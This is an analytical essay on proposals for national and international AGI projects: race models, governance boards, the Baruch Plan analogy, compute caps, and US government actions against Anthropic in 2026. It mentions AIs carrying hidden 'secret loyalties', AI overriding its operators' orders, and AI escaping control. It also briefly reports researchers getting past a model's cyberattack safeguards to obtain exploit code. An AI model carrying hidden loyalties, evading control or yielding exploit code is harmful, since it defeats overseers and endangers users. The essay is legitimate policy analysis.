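Hastings-Woodhouse also gives the fullest account of who would be in charge. Congress would create a board of civilian technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training or using a model. At several points, including before training began and before the project used a new model for its own research, staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue. Any technical employee could briefly halt a training run, and the president could halt one at any time. The board would have no say in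 how the government used the AI against its rivals.

| Proposal | Who may build | Who may not | Who gives orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Merged companies working with the government | No explicit ban, but all the leading companies would be inside | A government chain of command |
| The commission | Companies with federal contracts, and anyone else | Nobody | Not specified |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario | The government project and its contractors | Anyone who cannot get enough compute | The president and project leaders, with a board that can block training |

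One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but that agency is separate from the projects it regulates. The AI board would have a legal veto but would be part of a project meant to build AGI before China. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety staff were in a similar position, since they belonged to an agency that promoted nuclear power.

### Is a government project inevitable?

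Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast, arguing that the government would step in once officials understood how powerful the technology was. He predicted that the project would start between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that most technologies with military uses were never developed through a Manhattan-style project. Armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, but private firms produce most of these and the government is just a customer. Forethought adds that rising training costs suggest there will be fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both make money.

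*Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that the forecast could help cause the race it describes. The commission's recommendation is consistent with this, but its timing alone doesn't show that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper, makes the best-known argument that AI development would be safer if a government project replaced several competing companies. It models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

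The race also depends on two other numbers. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ, so when µ is small, a team can overtake a more capable rival by neglecting safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is 0.01 × *se*/µ. The cut also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected loss is 0.01/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the expected gain and loss are equal, at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*).

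Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Every team's capability | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

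The next table applies these formulas to races between two and five teams with maximum enmity (*e* = 1). Abandoning all precautions makes up for the largest possible gap in capability at µ = 1, but for only a third of that gap at µ = 3.

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 3 | Five teams, µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
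| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 30% | 54% |

In all these examples, five teams are more dangerous than two, and more knowledge never reduces the danger and usually increases it, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

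In this model, a lone team has no competitors and so no reason to give up any safety. Its risk is zero, but only because the model assumes that full precautions remove all danger. Even a monopoly that took every known precaution could cause a disaster, since, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, nobody yet knows how to control AI that exceeds human intelligence, and researchers may not solve the problem in the next few years.

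The model also assumes that safety always slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that developers may need some kinds of safety to make AI work well in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator that could enforce a high minimum level of safety on every team would reduce the risk without closing any team.

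A national project would also leave foreign competitors in the race, so its effect on risk depends on how other countries respond. Suppose that two American teams and one Chinese team compete, with µ = 1 and a moderate enmity of 0.5, and that nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33 per cent. If the American teams merge and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. But if the merger looks to China like a bid for domination and raises enmity to 1, the risk rises to 50 per cent.

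### Racing at home and with China

In a study for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar examine a single Western project in detail, beginning with competition between Western companies. Merging the companies would reduce this competition, though teams inside the project might still compete. The benefit also depends on the alternative, because regulators could limit dangerous competition between separate companies, and companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by looking for faults in each other's models.

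The effect on the race with China is less certain. Combining the West's computers could increase the American lead, which would give the project more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow the project throughout. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. And a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

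Some readers disagreed with Davidson and Hadshar about what follows from this. One thought that centralisation would slow AI down a great deal, which would be an advantage if researchers needed more time to make it safe. Another argued that it is easier to persuade one project to stop than several.

A third reader compared building an AI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some catastrophic ones. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, five projects have a 23 per cent chance of causing at least one. Davidson replied that one responsible developer might also keep the others from causing a catastrophe, by discovering a reliable way to control AI or producing convincing evidence that ordinary training methods are dangerous. They disagreed mainly about whether a safe AI could protect people from a dangerous one built by someone else. Davidson thought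 this likely for the next few years, but accepted that this could change once AI could design weapons that might destroy the world.

### Stolen weights

A single project would be easier to defend, but Forethought notes that it would be a more attractive target, so spies might attack it earlier and try harder.

A commenter who favoured centralisation used made-up numbers to illustrate how having several projects could make theft more likely. If China had a 50 per cent chance of stealing the weights from a single project, dividing its efforts among three might lower its chance against each to 33 per cent, but its chance of succeeding at least once would be 70 per cent. This calculation assumes that the three attempts are independent. If the same weakness exposed either all three projects or none of them, the chance would be 33 per cent, lower than for the single project.

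Hadshar replied that separate projects only need to be secure enough, even if they are less secure than a single one. Hadshar expected that the American government could protect between two and five projects against most ordinary operations by leading states, and perhaps against their top-priority ones. Even a single, heavily guarded programme can leak, as the original Manhattan Project did.

### Who would control the project

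Forethought's main objection to centralisation is that it would concentrate power. With several developers, each has to sell its best models or lose customers to the others. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself, which would leave everyone else much weaker. The monopoly would also be closer to the president than any one of several companies could be.

The worst case is a coup. People who attempt one normally need many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that AI would need principles that override its operators' orders for the same reason that soldiers should refuse illegal ones. Forethought is especially worried about "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI to serve its developers or some other small group. Developers might find these easier to install undetected in a single project.

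Aschenbrenner saw the danger of a coup as an argument for a government project, because a company that built superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argued that the American army could already seize power, but that the constitution, the courts and generals who would refuse to take part prevent it. He also argued that nobody gives companies nuclear weapons as a check on the government's arsenal.

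This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to one company, but a weaker one for giving it to a single state project. The institutions Aschenbrenner relies on work partly because a would-be dictator needs other people's cooperation, and powerful AI could remove that need. Having several developers wouldn't guarantee safety either. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that fierce competition might give chief executives an excuse to skip the checks that would reveal secret loyalties.

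Forethought suggests limiting a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Private companies would then adapt and sell the project's models. American nuclear power once had a similar arrangement, with private reactors and state-owned fuel. However, the limits would be set by policy, and Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring them.

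Their tentative conclusion against centralisation also depends on how likely they think people are to lose control of AI. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thought it was 50 per cent might accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it. One commenter said that control by almost any human group would be better than control by none. One author replied that some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

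In a later exchange one of the pair, apparently Davidson, had become more worried about competition between developers and thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six. If that is right, a government should perhaps use licensing to limit the number of frontier developers instead of creating a monopoly.

### How rivals might react

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to disable other countries' nuclear deterrents. But if China and Russia believed this too, they would have good reason to stop an American project before it finished, perhaps by attacking its data centres. They would have less reason to attack if they could steal the results, so better security would make an attack more likely. But if they did steal the results,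 the United States would lose its lead.

They consider and reject three ways to avoid this problem. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no need to race them. The project might stay secret, but its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or rivals might expect to win, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time for safety.

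Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, but only the order given here fits its text.) With these numbers, a country should hold back unless it thinks the other is at least 89 per cent likely to race, so even modest reassurance from inspections could be enough.

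The result depends on assigning a low value to winning alone. A government that valued it at more than 10 points would race whatever its rival did, and Aschenbrenner's readers might well value an American victory that highly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

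Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, with methods ranging from secret cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Since every state knows this, none dares to try. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would respond to provocation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside. They would expect rivals to sabotage an openly declared Manhattan Project for AGI, since it would be a bid of this kind.

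In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) are less sure that a country would attack a rival's AI project. They point out that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over work that looks harmless, though that could change if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed. They compare this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than let a rival gain an advantage.

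The early nuclear age supports some of their doubts. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but did not attack. The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by catching up, which is how Forethought expects China to respond to a single Western AI project. Sabotage may be more tempting now, because a government can carry out a cyberattack from a distance and deny responsibility.

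Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme intended to beat China could prompt it to start racing. They recommend that the United States improve AI safety both on its own and with other countries, whereas some supporters of centralisation would invite other governments to share control of the project.

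## Proposals for an international AI project with exclusive rights

Some supporters of centralisation want several governments to run one AI project together and ban everyone else, including their own companies, from competing with it. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the State Department published a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command, and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity agency. The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material in quantity. Nations could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research.

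The consultants did not think a treaty banning bombs would be enough, even with inspections. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector would have to guess how the government meant to use the plant. If no nation could lawfully run such a plant, finding a nation running one would prove a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so a country that seized the ones on its soil would not gain a large lead.

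Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could escape it by using its Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, before controls were in place, and that the veto stay.

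Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, and many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any agreement that stopped them.

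*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a proposal inspired by the Baruch Plan, says the plan nearly succeeded. The vote in the UN's atomic energy commission at the end of 1946 gives that impression, since ten countries voted in favour and none against. But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet agreement. The talks stopped in 1949, shortly before the first Soviet nuclear test.

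### One builder under a worldwide cap

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) apply much the same principle to AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Any larger training run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose, as with an unauthorised uranium plant. Later estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released earlier that year, at about twenty times that amount, so the cap would have stopped companies from training another model of that size. Companies could still build specialised systems, for example to read medical scans or detect fraud.

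MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs whose workings people could understand and whose limits they could prove. It would build more capable models only if it found some. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for such designs, and that one central laboratory might find them more slowly than many independent groups.

Any country could join, but only carefully vetted researchers could work on the most advanced systems. MAGIC would check its discoveries before sharing them, even with members, because a technique that makes a small model more capable could also make a large one much more powerful. Members would have to trust an institution that might withhold its most important findings from them, and the proposal includes no voting rule for controlling it. This is a large gap, because veto rights were one of the main disputes in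 1946.

Members would enforce the cap by requiring cloud-computing companies to block training runs that exceed it. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which was addressed to the British AI safety summit of November 2023 despite its later date, adds a middle category of models somewhat below the cap, which companies could train if they first convinced a regulator that the risk was acceptably low. Governments would also practise shutting AI down, perhaps by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. A companion draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons.

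### Stopping first and building later

By 2024 ControlAI, a campaign group that Miotti leads, was proposing a long halt before any attempt at transformative AI. Under its plan, *A Narrow Path*, countries would first pass laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from ending the halt, and finally develop the science needed to keep powerful AI under human control.

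ControlAI's plan includes a joint laboratory called GUARD. One reader called it an international Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors, and suggested that companies would accept it more readily if GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions. Another reader objected to the plan's rule against AI systems improving other AI systems. ControlAI had limited the rule to systems that developers produce by mathematical optimisation rather than by writing code, but that describes nearly all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT.

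*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that nobody be allowed to train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training that used between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and supervision. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only at monitored sites. People could keep using existing models.

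The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because a cap on computing weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^24 operations using about 59,000 times less computing, and a single H100 chip could complete the training in less than a day. MAGIC would lower its cap over time, but governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

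The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that could later admit other powerful countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up after about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up after a couple of years. They therefore want every country to take part, willingly or under pressure.

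A related draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would allow only member countries to do supervised AI work or own the relevant chips. Under *Article III*, the council would decide by consensus, or by majority vote if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours. If Washington and Beijing were the council's only members, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

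During the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, no government or international body would have the exclusive right to build the restricted AI. They include a joint project only among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. The project would be cautious and globally monitored. Other possible conditions are agreement among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence work and several years of success in solving related problems.

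### Projects led by the United States

Both of these plans try to include China from the start. Forethought's draft treaty instead begins with nine democracies: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. *An international project to develop AGI*, a newsletter edition of the proposal, takes Intelsat as its model. This satellite consortium was founded in 1964, and its American member at first held about 61 per cent of the votes.

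Members of the AI project would vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would have 52 per cent, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, and the other eight founders would have 15 per cent between them. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the vote, and the nine founders together would have just enough, with 67 per cent.

The United States could end up with more than 52 per cent of the votes, because companies could buy some of the remaining shares but would get no votes with them. If companies bought all 23 per cent on offer and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the other 77 percentage points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could make major decisions alone. The proposal's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits that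 requirement.

The summary and the treaty also differ on the ban. In the summary, members forbid all frontier training outside the project. The treaty sets a limit of 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's, and lets the project approve exceptions for AI that could not do much AI research by itself.

Forethought's proposal relies partly on physical controls to restrain the leading member. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, every founding member could shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* includes a similar safeguard. One international body would control computing power and models, while states would keep ways to switch them off. But a shared off switch makes the project easier to sabotage, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse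 it.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States build frontier AI with European and Asian allies and with companies such as Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. The American government would make the decisions, and its partners could only object or leave. Belfield thinks including China is neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high.

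Belfield expressly rejects banning private developers. Instead, the partnership would get the newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively, until the next generation arrived. Companies outside it could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. If the partnership bought every advanced chip, though, the effect would be close to a ban on private frontier AI. Belfield would start with a pilot project and expand it only if it worked, so governments could stop before reaching that point. He models the partnership mainly on the F-35 fighter program, which several allies paid for and which became notorious for delays and overspending.

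The United States might share control to split the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and to secure supplies. Taiwan and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, could in theory withhold supplies and help start a rival project. Belfield doubts they would, since the Asian allies depend on American military protection.

The table shows how four of the plans would reward members and put pressure on others.

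| Plan | What members would gain | What would happen to other countries |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Scientific discoveries first, and a share of the economic gains later | No AI chips, chip designs or chipmaking machines |
| Scher and colleagues | Security, and computing for permitted uses | Export controls and sanctions, then action to disrupt any attempt at superintelligence |
| Forethought | Profits in proportion to investment, and the right to buy the best chips | A share of profits and access to some models if they cooperate; no AI-related trade if they do not |
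| Allied partnership | Access to the models, with the United States first | Little or no access to the newest chips |

Forethought's proposed payments to cooperative outsiders give them a reason not to steal the technology or race for it, but not much say in the project. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a group of democracies would lack legitimacy and could not see what its rivals were doing, and that inspectors need access to the places where the danger is. This objection is particularly serious for plans that exclude China, the country most able to build a competing system.

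### How the restrictions might end

A temporary ban needs a way to end, but most proposals say little about how it would. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified an achievement that would end the agreement. They mostly set time limits or rules for withdrawal.

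Each way of ending an AI agreement has a weakness. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the whole period preparing to resume. A panel of experts could judge the danger more directly, but governments might not accept its verdict. An absence of accidents with existing models would be weak evidence that stronger ones are safe.

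Finke also assesses the joint project that Scher and colleagues include among their conditions. People could easily verify that it existed, and it would let developers spend more on safety without losing a race. But its existence would not show that anyone had solved the technical problems. Governments might hesitate to create a body that could become more powerful than them. And if the agreement required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the restrictions in force by refusing.

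Finke's own solution is a five-year agreement that would immediately create an organisation to work out the conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took roughly that long, so members would have a chance to respond if an outsider started building one.

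Time-limited restrictions are probably easier for governments to accept than an open-ended halt, but they could lapse while the danger remained. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

### The case for exempting nobody

A joint project would end the race between its members, but it would still have to build the dangerous system. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to make advanced AI follow human values. If so, giving one of these bodies an exclusive licence would not solve that problem.

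ControlAI has moved towards this view. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour set out its newer policy that no company or government anywhere should build superintelligence. ControlAI's earlier plan included a joint laboratory, but they don't mention one here. They would enforce the ban through mutual inspections, trade penalties and, as a last resort, a right of self-defence.

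Leahy and Alfour also try to avoid the dispute over who goes first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. Their restrictions on data centres and other resources would begin only once enough countries had joined, so no country would have to give up an advantage and hope that its rivals followed. This makes signing safer, though each government would still have to believe that inspections could detect cheating.

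Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likewise wants legal limits on the computing used to train and run AI, and argues that people could not control a system more capable than themselves. On this view, a government that built superintelligence to gain power would lose power to it. Aguirre would instead develop AI tools that lack at least one of independence, broad ability and superhuman intelligence. According to Finke, Aguirre's 2023 version called for never building certain kinds of AI. In the 2025 version, Aguirre accepts that people might eventually choose to build them, once they have the knowledge and institutions to do so safely, but says the decision should belong to "humanity as a whole".

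One reply is that a ban meant to be permanent may not last. Leahy and Alfour themselves cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. They use it to show that banning new American data centres would not stop superintelligence, but falling costs would also make a worldwide ban harder to maintain. Scher and colleagues accept that if a secret project were about to defeat their agreement, leaders might have to choose between keeping it and building superintelligence themselves. A careful joint project would give leaders a better option if it had made real progress on safety by then.

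The other reply is that safety research needs advanced AI systems. Forethought expects these systems to do far more safety research than people could, and wants a monopoly partly so that developers can slow down once such systems exist. It thinks developers could control systems that were only about as capable as people, or even pay them to cooperate. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might be too weak to solve the safety problem quickly, that stronger ones might already be dangerous, and that developers could not be confident of controlling either.

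Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems. This makes building such a system dangerous, but it also means years of successful research on weaker models might not show that a method would work on superintelligence. Someone would eventually have to test the method on a stronger system, or the halt would have to become permanent. They therefore disagree with supporters of MAGIC largely about how much researchers must learn before a joint project begins.

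Forethought's proposal has become more tentative for different reasons. Its author now thinks that AI may improve itself less explosively than expected, and that companies may solve the control problem because customers want AI that does what they ask. Both would weaken the case for any monopoly, national or international.

A compromise is to restrict the joint project as well. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a proposal from the Canadian think tank CIGI, would confine very high-risk AI to an international laboratory but ban AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safeguards existed. The laboratory would have exclusive rights to very high-risk AI but no permission to build superintelligence. But officials would have to decide which category a model belonged to before anyone built it, and developers often discover what a model can do only after training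 it.

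## Government control over AI companies in the United States and China in 2026

The American and Chinese governments were gaining influence over the companies that already build frontier AI while researchers were drafting treaties for joint AI projects. By December 2026, the governments' interventions had mainly affected who could use finished models and when companies could release them. Neither government had taken over a leading developer or banned private firms from training new models.

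### A bill that mentions nationalisation

In September 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require anyone using more than 10^26 operations to develop a model to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories. Officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights, and would test for dangers such as an AI deceiving its operators or escaping their control.

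The department would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". These would only be proposals, and Congress would almost certainly have to pass another law to nationalise anything. The Cairo Review notes the same phrase in a draft bill by another senator, Marsha Blackburn, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

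The bill would affect releases more immediately. A developer that stayed out of the programme could not sell, publish or otherwise give outsiders access to its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a company that took part and handed over what officials asked for could release a model that had done badly in the tests. Congress had not passed the bill by December 2026.

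### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was supplying its Claude models for classified work when the Pentagon demanded to use them without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until that Friday to comply. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to obtain the company's software without its consent. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky for the armed forces to use and the second that it was essential to them.

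The government did not use the Act. Instead, on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth gave the company six months to hand over its work to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Taken literally, that order could have crippled the company, because Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power and both work for the Pentagon. In practice, the supply chain risk designation has kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

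Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products.

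On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

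The judges in Washington disagreed about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intentions. The majority held that only the company's actions mattered. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress wrote the law to stop saboteurs who use deception. She warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor could count as a risk just for being willing to enforce limits in its own contract. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, raises the same concern.

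Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

The designation did not change who owned Anthropic, what it could train or whether it could sell to the public. Some parts of the government also kept using its models. Reports in early June suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese computer networks.

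### Early access before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary system for checking new models. The director of the NSA decides which ones count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their ability to attack computer systems. Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. Earlier drafts of the order had set the access period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

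The order's section on frontier models states that it does not authorise compulsory licences or permits for developing or releasing AI, so companies could still do both without permission. But The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives believed the government expected early access and constant consultation regardless of the order. A company that wants federal contracts, or help getting chips and electricity, might find such a request hard to refuse.

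Outsiders had little information for judging how voluntary the system was. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different law to restrict a model that was already on sale. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

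At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown late that evening in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

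The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it. The June order's clause about licences did not protect Anthropic, because it limited only the powers created by one section of that order, and the Commerce Department was using powers it already had.

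The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests than before.

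Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what had satisfied the Commerce Department. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

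The government had kept Fable 5, a leading AI model, from the public for eighteen days without owning any of Anthropic or passing a new law. Unlike a downloaded encryption program or an open-weight model, Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic used or rented, so the company could withdraw it within hours.

The directive did not forbid Anthropic from training new models, although a lasting ban on its foreign staff could have slowed that work. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by law.

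### The White House Accord

In September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The companies promised internal safety controls, monitoring by their own staff, independent audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the Accord as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

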